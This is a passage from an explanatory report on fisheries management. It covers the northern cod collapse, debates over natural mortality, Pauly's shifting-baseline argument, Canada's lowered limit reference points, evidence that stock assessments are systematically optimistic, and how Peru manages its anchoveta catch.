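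*Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994) tests that explanation with catch and survey data up to 1992. The usual assessment model treats the survey's errors for each age of fish as independent. On that assumption, natural mortality appeared to have jumped by about 2.4 in the winter of 1991, from a normal level of 0.2. But errors for different ages tend to be correlated. A survey that overestimates the three-year-olds usually overestimates the four-year-olds too, perhaps because the net was working unusually well that year. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for this, the model fitted far better and the estimated jump shrank to 0.31, with a standard error of 0.43, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the revised model, the number of cod had been falling since 1985, and fishing mortality among the older fish was above 1 in 1989 and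 1990.

This result is weaker than it may look because its standard error is so large that the data were also compatible with an increase of around 1, which would have been disastrous for the cod. When Myers and Cadigan added data for 1993, they found a significant and lasting increase of 0.86. They distrusted this estimate, partly because hardly anyone had sampled that year's catch and the model still fitted the surveys badly. They also noted that the cold and ice of 1991 had been common between 1800 and 1950, when the stock sustained a large fishery. They concluded that fishing had been heavy enough to cause the collapse whether or not natural deaths had risen.

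Another possible cause of the collapse was a shortage of young fish. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman found no such shortage in six collapsed Canadian cod stocks, although their method would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 percent.

George Winters had warned in a 1986 internal paper that the assessments were too high, but he came to defend the later ones. In *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, Winters and Brattey (1998) argued that the stock had been stable until about 1991. Catch rates had risen between 1986 and 1991 in cod traps, which are fixed along the coast and so cannot follow the fish. They also used tagging to estimate the size of the stock. If boats catch a tenth of the tagged fish, they have probably caught about a tenth of the stock, after allowing for lost and unreported tags. This method gave 450,000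 tonnes of cod in 1990 and 675,000 in 1991, whereas Myers and Cadigan's model implied 250,000 and 150,000.

Trap catches mainly reflect how many young cod are joining the stock, so they can be good even when losses among older fish are heavy. The tagging estimate kept rising, reaching 800,000 tonnes in 1992, when almost every other sign indicated decline, but that figure rests on only 17 returned tags.

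The continued decline of cod after the closure is the best evidence that fishing was not the only cause. By Winters and Brattey's figures, the weight of cod in the offshore survey fell about fifty-fold between 1990 and 1996, and there was no commercial fishery for most of that time. In the current government model, from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), natural mortality for cod aged five and over was below 0.4 before the 1990s and peaked at about 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. The rise coincided with the 1991 collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. In the same model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did through most of the 1950s to the 1980s, so the model does not rule out fishing as a cause.

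Such estimates need some caution because a stock model tends to count as natural mortality any deaths that the catch records do not explain, including fish that crews caught and did not report. The current model allows for unreported catches, and Winters and Brattey cite a judgement that these would have had to be unrealistically large to explain the collapse. The department acknowledges that it does not fully understand what drives the large changes in natural mortality. Even so, a real rise in natural deaths in the early 1990s now seems much more likely than it did in 1994, though the state of the stock between 1986 and 1991 remains in dispute.

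### Whether an earlier cut would have saved the stock

If fishing was the main cause of the decline, the warning of January 1989 left time to act. Myers and Cadigan estimated that there were about 600 million cod aged three or more at the start of 1989 and 200 million at the start of 1992, which means the number halved about every two years. An annual survey can track a decline at that speed, and if a government responds within a year, the stock shrinks by less than a third before it acts.

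The advised quota might still have been too high. A fishing mortality of 1.0 leaves 30 percent of the older cod alive after a year, given the natural mortality of 0.2 that Myers and Cadigan assumed. A rough calculation suggests that cutting the 1989 catch from 253,000 tonnes to 125,000 would have lowered their fishing mortality to about 0.4 and raised survival to about 55 percent, but Harris believed that the spawning stock would keep declining until fishing mortality fell below 0.3. By Myers and Cadigan's estimates, the scientists had also based their advice on too high a figure for the stock. Following the advice would have slowed the decline and given the scientists time to recommend a lower quota in their next assessments, though ministers would have had to follow that advice too.

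Under the current government model, however, more frequent surveys would have shown the crash in finer detail without giving managers any more catch to cut after July 1992, since a quota controls only the deaths that fishing causes. At a natural mortality of 2.5, only 8 percent of the cod survive from one autumn survey to the next (e^(−2.5) = 0.08), and the stock halves about every three months, even if nobody fishes.

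Because quota cuts were delayed, boats took roughly 250,000 tonnes more cod between 1989 and 1991 than they would have taken at 125,000 tonnes a year. Even on the generous assumption that all of it would still have been alive at the start of the crash, and ignoring growth and breeding, little would have survived. About 205,000 tonnes would have been left after a year at the old natural mortality of 0.2, but at 2.5 only about 20,000 tonnes would have been left after one year and less than 2,000 after two.

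Taylor finds it hard to believe that the lower quotas would have done no good, and says the decline more or less stopped when the fishing did. The current model does not support the second claim, since it shows the spawning stock falling until 1995. But Taylor's doubt is reasonable under either account. If natural causes kill the same share of a stock whatever its size, a stock that is twice as large before the crash is also twice as large after it, and needs one fewer doubling to recover. The advantage would have been smaller if the cod were starving, because more cod would have been competing for the same few capelin.

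## Shifting baselines and the northern cod's return to healthy status

In 2026, 34 years after closing the northern cod fishery, the Canadian government announced that the stock was healthy. The cod had increased since the 1990s, but the fisheries department had also lowered the stock size it judges them against. Even with an accurate estimate, managers will act late or not at all if they compare it with too low a standard.

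### Pauly's argument and the tests of it

In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how scientists' idea of a normal fish stock can shrink over generations. Scientists take the stocks they find at the start of their careers as normal and judge later changes against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. Each generation notices only the loss within its own working life, much as people may stop noticing AI abilities that once surprised them. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, every generation reports a loss of half, but by the end seven-eighths of the fish have gone. Restoration targets fall too, because scientists aim to return stocks to the state they first knew.

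Pauly supported this with anecdotes. One concerned a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly complained that fisheries science had no way of using such accounts and so ignored some of its oldest evidence. He did not test in the essay whether anyone's baseline had shifted.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues ran such a test in 2005 in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations about once-plentiful species and fishing sites that were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young ones. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young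 fishers realised that large species had ever been common. In interviews for *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers also tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones.

Fishers may remember a good day as better than it was, and older fishers have had more days on which to set a personal record. A longer career alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference, but nobody can tell from the interviews how much exaggeration added to it.

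Photographs avoid this problem. On party boats in Key West, Florida, crews hang the day's largest fish on a board at the dock, and one photographer recorded these displays from 1956 to 1985. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) added pictures from 2007 and measured 1,275 fish against the height of the boards. The average trophy fish fell from 19.9 kg in the late 1950s to 2.3 kg in 2007. The price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 after adjusting for inflation, and passenger numbers did not fall between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan concluded that the anglers' baseline had shifted. Pauly (2016) captioned a picture from the 1980s "They are still happy and proud" in his talk *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*.

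The photographs are good evidence about the fish but weaker evidence about the anglers. Ticket prices also depend on fuel, wages and competition, and some passengers may mainly want a day at sea. Most of the decline in size came from a shift from large groupers to small snappers, although the sharks also got shorter, from about 195 cm to 91 cm. Bans on landing two grouper species explain part of the change, but the decline remained significant when McClenachan left out protected species. The 1950s were not an untouched baseline, because commercial boats had fished the large groupers since at least the 1880s.

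Wider evidence for the syndrome is mixed. Mongabay's *Researchers interview villagers in Yorkshire to prove the unreliability of people’s perception* (2009) reports that E. J. Milner-Gulland and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, wrote that one of the biggest problems in assessing the syndrome was a lack of evidence that it occurs. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of it in the British public's beliefs about birds. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a conservation management study, found that experience had no significant effect on participants' views of a species' current, maximum or target abundance. Its power analysis suggested that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter in practice.

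That negative result is more relevant to Pauly's claim than the interviews with fishers are, because Pauly was writing about the professionals who set targets. They have written records to correct their memories. For an agency with 70 years of data, the way it uses those data to set a standard is a greater danger than forgetting the past.

Another objection is that an ecosystem can change. If the sea can no longer feed as many cod as it did in 1960, a target based on 1960 is unattainable, and insisting on it would also be an error.

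### How the limit for northern cod fell

Canada sorts its fish stocks into three zones. A stock below its limit reference point is in the critical zone, where the department considers it to be suffering serious harm. A stock above a second, higher reference point is in the healthy zone, and a stock between the two points is in the cautious zone.

In 2010 Fisheries and Oceans Canada set the limit for northern cod at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. One of the department's scientists later told Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that it chose this level because the stock no longer produced good numbers of young fish below it. But the stock had fallen so quickly that there were few observations between that level and almost nothing, so the scientist expected that more information might change the limit. The department reviewed the limit in its *Evaluation of the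 biomass limit reference point for Northern Cod* (2019) and kept it. Its *Stock assessment of Northern cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2019* (2019) put the stock at 48 percent of the limit.

The 1980s baseline that defenders of the old limit relied on was already low, since the stock then weighed little more than a third of what it had in the early 1960s. A limit can still reasonably be well below the historical peak, because it marks a danger level rather than a target.

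Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes how a scientific meeting in October 2023 replaced both the model and the limit. The new model starts in 1954 instead of 1983 and adds surveys of juvenile cod and capelin. These additions let scientists estimate how the number of young fish depends on the number of spawners. From that they estimated BMSY, the spawning biomass that would support the largest catch boats could take indefinitely. They set the new limit at 40 percent of BMSY, using averages over the whole period since 1954.

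The old model estimated the 2021 spawning biomass at 411,000 tonnes, and the new one estimated it at 368,000. Yet the stock went from 0.52 to 1.16 times the limit, which moved it from the critical zone to the cautious zone. The department said this change came from lowering the limit, not from finding more cod.

Later assessments kept the 40 percent rule, but the limit continued to fall. The table uses figures from the 2019 assessment, the 2023 framework, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), and the 2026 assessment. Dividing each biomass by its ratio to the limit gives the limit in tonnes.

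| Assessment | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | Ratio to limit | Implied limit (tonnes) | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 398,000 | 0.48 | 830,000 | Critical |
| 2021, old framework | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 | Critical |
| 2021, new framework | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 | Cautious |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 | Cautious |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 | Above critical |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 | Healthy |

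The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as roughly 40 percent higher than the new one. But the framework's figures put the new limit at about 40 percent *of* the old one, which may be the intended meaning.

Canadian law requires a rebuilding plan for a stock at or below its limit (Northern Cod Working Group, 2023), so after the change of zone northern cod no longer needed one (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2024). The Government of Canada (2024) also ended the moratorium on 26 June 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. This was a modest step, since a small inshore fishery was already allowed to take up to 13,000 tonnes a year.

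The quota then rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. The minister justified the increase in the Government of Canada's *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) by pointing out that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was larger than scientists had thought the year before. But the 2025 assessment estimated a 71 percent chance that the stock would shrink by 2028 if total removals were about 42,600 tonnes a year, close to what the government later authorised.

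A year later the outlook had reversed. In its 2026 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated a 36 percent chance that the stock would decline within three years at almost the same level of removals. It also defined the healthy zone for the first time, as anything above 80 percent of BMSY, and estimated a 70 percent chance that the stock was in it. In June the minister raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

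### Whether the cod increased

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the classification has changed more than the stock. Rebecca Schijns, a scientist at the conservation charity, pointed out that the department would have called the same amount of fish critically depleted a few years earlier. She is correct, since 542,000 tonnes is 69 percent of the limit that applied in 2021. Between the 2021 and 2026 assessments, the ratio of stock to limit rose 4.4-fold because the estimated stock grew 1.3-fold and the limit fell to less than a third of its old value.

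The department concedes part of this, acknowledging in the 2026 assessment that falling reference points have tended to make the stock's status appear to improve more than the change in biomass supports.

Oceana Canada goes further and denies that the amount of cod has increased meaningfully. The department has a better case on this point. It now estimates that spawning biomass grew 60 percent, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and this growth contributed much more to the improved ratio of biomass to the limit than the falling limit did. Conditions had also improved, with capelin close to their highest level since their collapse in 1991 and natural mortality down to 0.26, about half its average since 1995.

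The estimate of how fast the stock grew, however, depends on whether recent tagging data are included. Scientists tag cod and count how many tags fishers send back. When reported catches rose from 15,700 tonnes in 2024 to 28,200 in 2025, more tags should have come back, but the number did not increase. Taken at face value, this means boats were catching a small share of a large stock, which conflicts with the surveys and catch records. Fishers may be returning fewer of the tags they find, or scientists may have tagged too few cod in the north, where numbers seem to be growing. The surveys could also be undercounting cod if more of them now spend the winter inshore, where the research ships do not go. As an interim measure, the department left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards.

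The effect on past estimates was large. The 2024 assessment put the spawning biomass in 2022 at 462,000 tonnes, the 2025 assessment at 541,000 and the 2026 assessment at 284,000. The 95 percent confidence intervals of the last two do not overlap. With the recent tags, the stock was estimated to be about as large in 2022 as in 2025, and without them it was estimated to have grown by more than half in those three years. Managers still had no settled estimate of the 2022 stock four years later, so the monitoring lag was longer than the annual schedule of assessments suggests.

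The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, also reported strong catches. In its *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026), Steve Ryan, who represents one of the fleets, described several boats doing well around Bonavista until early December and one trip that landed over 60,000 pounds in three days. These catches are useful evidence that the cod are not only in the north. But trawlers also had high catch rates in the Bonavista corridor around 1990, while the stock as a whole was shrinking, so good fishing there is weak evidence of the stock's total size.

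The department's strongest argument for the higher quota is that fishing now kills few cod. Fishing mortality was 0.04 in 2025, compared with at least 0.45 in 1988 by the Harris panel's estimate. At 2025 rates, fishing alone would remove about 4 percent of the fish in a year and natural causes alone about 23 percent. But the fishing figure predates the latest quota increase. The government expects boats and anglers together to take 12 percent of the spawning biomass in the new season, or about 65,000 tonnes. That would probably roughly double fishing mortality from its 2025 level, but leave it far below the rates of the 1980s.

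Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, accepted that the stock was rebuilding and in the healthy zone but wanted total removals to stay at 42,867 tonnes until growth had lasted longer. It also objected that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch, which may amount to thousands of tonnes. The department's projections give an idea of what is at stake in this choice:

| Total removals per year (tonnes) | Chance of decline by 2029 | Chance of being critical in 2029 | Chance of being healthy in 2029 |
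|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |

In the model, the larger catch adds a modest risk. But the last two columns use the lowered reference points, and the chance of decline depends on a model whose estimate for 2022 had just changed by almost half. Since a quota can go up again the following year, waiting for another survey or two would have cost the industry little beyond some income. Gaps in the autumn 2025 survey strengthened the case for waiting.

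### Telling a justified revision from a shifted baseline

Whether a lower limit is justified depends on the reason for the old one. The department chose the 1980s average because the stock seemed unable to produce enough young fish below it. Scientists have since observed stock sizes that they could not observe in 2010. Since 2015 the number of young cod has averaged about 80 percent of its level before the collapse, although the spawning stock stayed well below the old limit. This is good evidence that the old limit was too high for its stated purpose. A baseline shifts in Pauly's sense when people forget earlier years, but the 2023 framework added three decades of earlier data. Oceans North did not object to revising the model at the time. Its adviser Gemma Rayner, quoted in Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023),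 called updating models an important part of evidence-based management.

The choice of the new limit is harder to defend. Regular, a scientist in the department who worked on the new model, recommended a different one in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025). He proposed the spawning biomass that produces half the maximum number of young fish, which keeps the reasoning behind the old limit but calculates it more formally. Regular found that BMSY can change by about a million tonnes depending on which years are averaged. A limit set at 40% of BMSY would then change by about 400,000 tonnes, more than the entire limit that the department adopted. Different assumptions about natural mortality changed the limit based on BMSY by 260,000 tonnes, but changed the one based on young fish by only 48,000.

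The 2023 meeting preferred BMSY because it accounts for how well young fish survive and grow, as well as how many there are. This matters for northern cod because young fish were plentiful after 2015, yet the stock hardly grew until 2025.

But the same feature can make a deteriorating stock look healthier. When natural mortality rises, the calculated BMSY falls, and the limit falls with it. The department warned in 2024 that the same weight of cod would then receive a better status. Each update also adds post-collapse years to a whole-period average. Of the 72 years from 1954 to 2025, 34 come after 1991. A baseline can therefore shift through the calculation alone, even if the scientists remember the stock of the 1960s.

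Lower productivity justifies a lower limit only if it is likely to last. Oceana Canada puts capelin biomass at roughly 20 percent of its level before the collapse. If it stays there, the sea may never again support as many cod as it did in the 1960s, and a limit of 790,000 tonnes could keep the fishery closed for decades with little benefit. If capelin recover, a limit based on years when they were scarce would allow managers to settle for a much smaller cod stock than the sea could feed.

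One way to tell the two apart is to see whether the limit rises when conditions improve. Capelin were plentiful by recent standards in 2024 and 2025, and natural mortality was low, but the limit fell again in 2026. Two good years are too few to be conclusive, and cod have become smaller for their age, which affects the calculation. Still, random corrections would raise the limit about as often as they lowered it, and it has fallen in all three assessments since the framework changed.

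The department could make the difference visible by fixing the limit in tonnes between major reviews and publishing each year's status against both the previous and current limits. The 2026 cod stock would be at 1.96 times the 2024 limit of 276,000 tonnes, just short of the healthy zone, which begins at twice the limit.

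## How common late and optimistic stock assessments are

The northern cod assessors had bad luck as well as bad indices. The fleet kept re-equipping, and the 1986 survey greatly overestimated the number of fish. It is hard to find out how often other assessments go wrong in the same way, because nobody counts every fish in a stock, so estimates can't be checked against a true figure. Researchers can, however, compare successive estimates for the same year.

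### Old estimates against new ones

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, made this comparison for 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. They gathered 986 assessments and compared the final-year spawning biomass in each of the 756 older ones, the figure managers would have acted on, with the figure for that year in the latest assessment of the same stock. To put large and small stocks on one scale, they divided each biomass by the stock's historical peak. They counted a stock below 40 percent of its peak as overfished and one below 10 percent as collapsed.

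The older assessments overstated this relative biomass for 66 percent of the stocks and understated it for 33 percent. On average they overstated it by 11.5 percent, which is equivalent to a short delay. A stock that halves every two years takes about four months to shrink from the overstated size to the true one.

Individual errors were often much larger. In 17 percent of the older assessments, the estimate was more than 1.5 times the latest estimate, and in 8.5 percent it was more than double. The 1987 assessment of northern cod would fall within that 17 percent, since it put the stock at about 1.7 times the figure assessors accepted three years later.

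From one assessment to the next, the estimate of the stock in the same year changed by a factor of 1.40 on average, while the estimated stock changed by a factor of only 1.12 from one year to the next. A typical revision was therefore as large as three years of typical change in one direction. The revisions were also far larger than the models' stated uncertainty.

With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks turned out to be about twice as high as they should have been, and those for undepleted stocks about a fifth too low. Both errors make stocks look more stable than they are, which in effect lengthens the monitoring lag because assessors recognise real declines and real growth late.

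For overfished stocks, most of the overstatement fell in the last year of each assessment, producing what Edgar and colleagues call phantom recoveries. If a stock stays flat at 20 percent of its peak, and an assessment gets the earlier years right but the last year too high, the stock appears to be growing. The next assessment removes that upturn but may add a new one at the end. Managers then overestimate the stock's size and mistake its direction. Bates warned in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) that this could lock in a collapse, because people may not notice the decline until it is too late for precautions.

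If current assessments are wrong in the same way as the older ones, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather than the 13 the assessments indicate. On the same assumption, 53 stocks rather than 41 have fallen below 20 percent of their peak, a level at which the supply of young fish often begins to decline. The abstract reports "85% more" collapsed stocks, which is a difference of 11 stocks.

### The latest estimate as a yardstick

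The comparison treats the latest assessment as the truth. Edgar and colleagues reason that it should be the most accurate on average because it uses the longest run of data and the most knowledge of the stock. This assumption can mislead for a single stock. The 2024 assessment's figure for northern cod in 2022 was 15 percent below the 2025 assessment's figure for that year, but 63 percent above the 2026 assessment's.

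The contrast between overfished and healthy stocks has a less obvious problem, because Edgar and colleagues sorted the stocks using the same assessments they used to judge the older estimates. If every stock were really at 40 percent of its peak, and each assessment were randomly 10 percentage points too high or too low, a stock whose latest estimate was 30 percent would count as overfished. Its older estimates, which would average 40 percent, would look a third too high. A stock whose latest estimate was 50 percent would count as healthy, and its older estimates would look a fifth too low. This resembles the published pattern, even though none of the assessments in the example is biased.

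Edgar and colleagues got nearly the same results when they sorted the stocks by their status five years before the end of the series. This is only partly reassuring if they still took that status from the latest assessment, because its errors in neighbouring years are probably similar. But sorting cannot explain the average overstatement across all 230 stocks. It also does not easily explain why the errors cluster in the final year, since a latest assessment that was too low throughout would make earlier assessments look too high in every year. So there is good evidence that assessments tend to be somewhat optimistic, especially about the present, though the twofold error for collapsed stocks may well be inflated.

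In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of Science, Froese and Pauly (2024) accepted the findings and argued that standard models overestimate how productive depleted stocks are. Such models can have more than 40 parameters, and modellers set some of them to values that have worked in the past. Froese and Pauly cite a test on nearly 100 stocks in which a two-parameter model followed the observed catches and biomasses better than a widely used complex one. Froese led that test, and Edgar and colleagues did not compare types of model, so it is still unclear whether simpler models would reduce the bias.

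Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, objected in a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2024) that many of the proposed remedies were already in place. Hilborn had led a global study that reported improving stocks, and Froese and Pauly suspect that phantom recoveries misled it. His objection is fair to the best-run fisheries, and Edgar and colleagues agree that some regions already follow much of their advice. But it does not change their estimate of the bias, and they found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

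The sample also favours well-documented stocks. The overstatement tended to be larger for stocks that had low commercial value, lived in fast-warming waters or had short data series, so assessments of poorly monitored fisheries could easily be more optimistic than the average.

### Sudden falls in productivity

A late or optimistic estimate does most harm when a stock suddenly becomes less able to replace the fish it loses. Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026), in *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, looked for such changes in 315 stocks between 1950 and 2020. They measured productivity as the growth a stock would have had without fishing:

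*S*(*t*) = *B*(*t* + 1) − *B*(*t*) + *C*(*t*),

where *B*(*t*) is the stock's total biomass in year *t* and *C*(*t*) is the catch. To each series they fitted a constant, a straight line, a curve and a sudden step. They accepted a step only if a separate detection method placed it within five years of the same date. By this test 81 stocks, more than a quarter, had shifted abruptly, 42 of them downwards and 39 upwards. Newfoundland cod was among the falls.

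Of the 42 stocks whose productivity fell, 11 later collapsed, meaning their biomass stayed below a quarter of its average for at least two years in a row. According to the University of Montpellier's *Detecting declines in fish stocks would help prevent the collapse of fisheries* (2026), stocks with such a fall were twice as likely to collapse, and the fall came 12 years before the collapse on average. The paper gives shorter lead times, mostly 4 to 12 years.

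The doubling matches the paper's figures, which imply that about 26 percent of stocks with an abrupt fall collapsed, compared with roughly 14 percent of the others. An abrupt fall would still be an unreliable warning of collapse, because about three-quarters of the stocks that had one did not collapse, and about three-quarters of the stocks that collapsed did not have one.

Pélissié and colleagues also tried a looser test that dropped the second detection method. It flagged 82 falls, and 21 of those stocks collapsed, again 26 percent. The stricter test therefore missed about half of these collapses, and its alarms were no more reliable, which is an argument for acting on weaker evidence.

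These shifts were all identified in hindsight. Pélissié and colleagues ignored shifts in the last five years of a series because they were too uncertain, and they acknowledge that it is still unknown how long detecting a shift would take in practice. If detection took five years, a fall that came four years before a collapse would give no warning, and one that came 12 years before would leave seven years to decide and act. In one case, *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* (2021) identified an abrupt shift in western Baltic cod that had happened well over a decade earlier, in the early 2000s.

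*Regional-Scale Declines in Productivity of Pink and Chum Salmon Stocks* explains that short-term swings in the number of young fish and noisy counts tend to hide changes in average productivity. Optimistic assessments can hide them too. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes normally grows by 10,000 tonnes a year and boats catch that much. If productivity drops to zero one year and the catch stays the same, the stock falls to 90,000 tonnes. If the new estimate is 9.8 percent too high, the average overstatement of biomass that Edgar and colleagues found, assessors will put the stock at 98,800 tonnes and calculate a productivity of 8,800 tonnes, slightly below normal, instead of zero.

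There may be earlier warning signs. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, as fishing slowly pushes a stock towards a tipping point, its size should fluctuate more and recover more slowly from disturbances. But changes in the wider ecosystem often act more like a sudden shock, which may not produce these signs. Cano, Jensen and Dakos (2025), in *Identifying fish populations prone to abrupt shifts via dynamical footprint analysis*, instead look for stocks that are prone to abrupt shifts. Managers could then be more careful with those stocks without waiting to detect a shift.

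Even prompt detection would not restore the lost productivity. Pélissié and colleagues found that abrupt falls in productivity were more common where the sea was warming quickly, but found no link with fishing intensity. Szuwalski and Hilborn (2015), in *Environment drives forage fish production*, argued that fishing plays little role in the productivity of small schooling fish such as herring. They also noted that fishing pressure can rise after a fall, because catches decline more slowly than biomass. Managers can prevent that rise regardless of what caused the fall.

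### What delay costs

Shertzer and Prager simulated a range of fisheries in which managers waited different lengths of time before cutting catches from a depleted stock. The longer they waited, the larger and longer the cuts had to be to return the spawning biomass to the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield. Prompt cuts rebuilt stocks sooner and also produced larger total catches. This suggests that delay reduces the total catch, although managers usually delay in order to protect it.

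Delay caused collapse most often in two situations. In one, each spawner produced fewer young as the stock shrank, an effect called depensation. In the other, fish became easier to catch as their numbers fell, the assessors did not know this, and boats were catching juveniles. The evidence for depensation is weak. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* describes analyses in which the number of young per spawner kept rising as stocks declined. There is much better evidence that fish can stay easy to catch while a stock shrinks, and northern cod is the best-known case.

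In 50-year simulations by Brown and colleagues, delays of less than five years hardly changed the total harvest. A 15-year delay reduced it by 40 percent on average if the stock's growth rate was declining, but by only 5 percent if the growth rate was rising. Fast-growing species collapsed more often than slow-growing ones over the 50 years, but the results were similar when the simulations covered the same number of generations. A five-year delay may therefore matter more for a fast-growing species such as sardines than for a slow-growing one such as orange roughy.

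These simulations delayed cuts but let increases take effect at once, because managers tend to behave that way. Managers in Atlantic Canada once had a rule of making only half of each cut that scientists recommended for groundfish, but all of each increase. When Brown and colleagues delayed increases as well, stocks with steady or rising growth rates collapsed less often. Waiting for a later assessment to confirm an apparent recovery before raising a quota would need no extra data, and would help most with the depleted stocks whose apparent recoveries so often disappear in later assessments.

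### Remedies that need less information

A lower harvest rate protects a stock even when nobody knows which way the assessment is wrong. If managers set a quota at 20 percent of the estimated stock and the estimate is twice the real stock, boats will take 40 percent of the real stock. With a target of 10 percent, they will take 20 percent. The lower rate also means a smaller catch in all the years when the estimate was right or too low.

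Froese and Pauly recommend using the lower confidence limit of an estimate when there is strong doubt about it. The principle is sound, but the revisions that Edgar and colleagues measured were much larger than the models' own uncertainty ranges, so a lower limit taken from one model would often still be too high. Edgar and colleagues propose, among other things, allowing for the errors of past assessments and having an independent "red team" develop pessimistic scenarios. They also note that decision-makers can see the scale of the uncertainty more easily when older assessments are shown alongside the latest one, which would take almost no effort.

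Other measures hardly depend on a stock estimate. Froese and Pauly list letting fish grow and reproduce before capture, using less damaging gear, closing some areas to fishing and catching fewer of the small fish that other species eat. The first of these would also spare young fish, and catching young fish was part of one of the situations in which Shertzer and Prager's simulated stocks collapsed most often.

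After the northern cod collapse, some fisheries scientists proposed closing areas large enough to limit the share of a stock that boats could reach. If a closure always shelters 40 percent of the fish, boats can take at most 60 percent, however wrong the assessment is. That limit is useful, but 60 percent is still a very high rate of fishing. Canada intended boats to take 20 percent of northern cod, and guaranteeing that limit by closure alone would require sheltering 80 percent of the stock. Fish also move. Northern cod came inshore every summer and crowded into one corridor as they declined, so a closure based on where they lived in one decade might have protected few of them in the next. Surveys inside a closed area can still improve assessments by helping scientists distinguish the effects of fishing from those of warming, as Edgar and colleagues point out.

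Monitoring a stock more closely as it nears its limit requires more information than these measures do, but only when little time is left. A stock that halves every four years takes eight years to reach its limit from four times that level, four years from twice that level, and about one year from 1.2 times that level. A survey every three years would be adequate at first, but later the stock could cross its limit between surveys. Surveys timed to each fishing season, like those for Peruvian anchoveta, are one way to shorten the interval.

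Managers have to start this closer monitoring early because they use the same optimistic estimates to judge how near a stock is to its limit. If an estimate is 1.5 times the true value, a stock that appears to be at 1.5 times its limit has already reached it. Based on the figures from Edgar and colleagues, starting when the estimate is twice the limit would cover the error in all but 8.5 percent of assessments, though it would probably cover a smaller share of assessments of depleted stocks.

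## Peruvian anchoveta and Bering Sea snow crab, two stocks that change quickly

Peruvian anchoveta, a small schooling fish, and eastern Bering Sea snow crab can both lose much of their population within a year or two. Peru surveys its main anchoveta stock about every six months and can stop the fleet within days. US scientists survey the snow crab once a year, but missed the 2020 survey.

### How Peru sets and stops the anchoveta catch

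Peru's fleet caught about 12 million tonnes of anchoveta in 1970. In 1972 a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, hit a stock that the fleet was already fishing heavily. By 1973 the catch had fallen to about 2 million tonnes, and it took roughly two decades to recover. The fishery is again the world's largest, with 8 percent of the global marine catch (Englander 2022, *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery*). Nearly all of the anchoveta becomes fishmeal and oil.

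Research ships now send sound pulses into the water and estimate the weight of fish from the echoes. The state marine research institute, IMARPE, passes the result to the Ministry of Production, which sets a quota for each of two seasons a year. According to the order for one season in the official gazette, El Peruano (2024), IMARPE assessed the stock as of 10 October 2024 and recommended an exploitation rate (roughly the share of the stock that boats take) of at most 0.35. The ministry set a quota of 2.51 million tonnes on 21 October and allowed fishing from 1 November, 22 days after the date of the estimate.

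Each boat has a fixed share of the quota. After every haul, the crew reports its position, the weight of the catch and the percentage of juveniles, meaning fish shorter than 12 cm. Officials see the reports on a digital map. When juveniles exceed 10 percent in an area, an official can draw a rectangle around the hauls and ban fishing there for three to five days. The ministry ordered 410 of these closures between 2017 and 2019.

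IMARPE can also use fishing vessels for a quick survey between its regular ones. In April 2023, it used 21 of them for five days (*Informe de la Operación EUREKA LXXIV*, 2023).

### The cancelled season of 2023 and the record since

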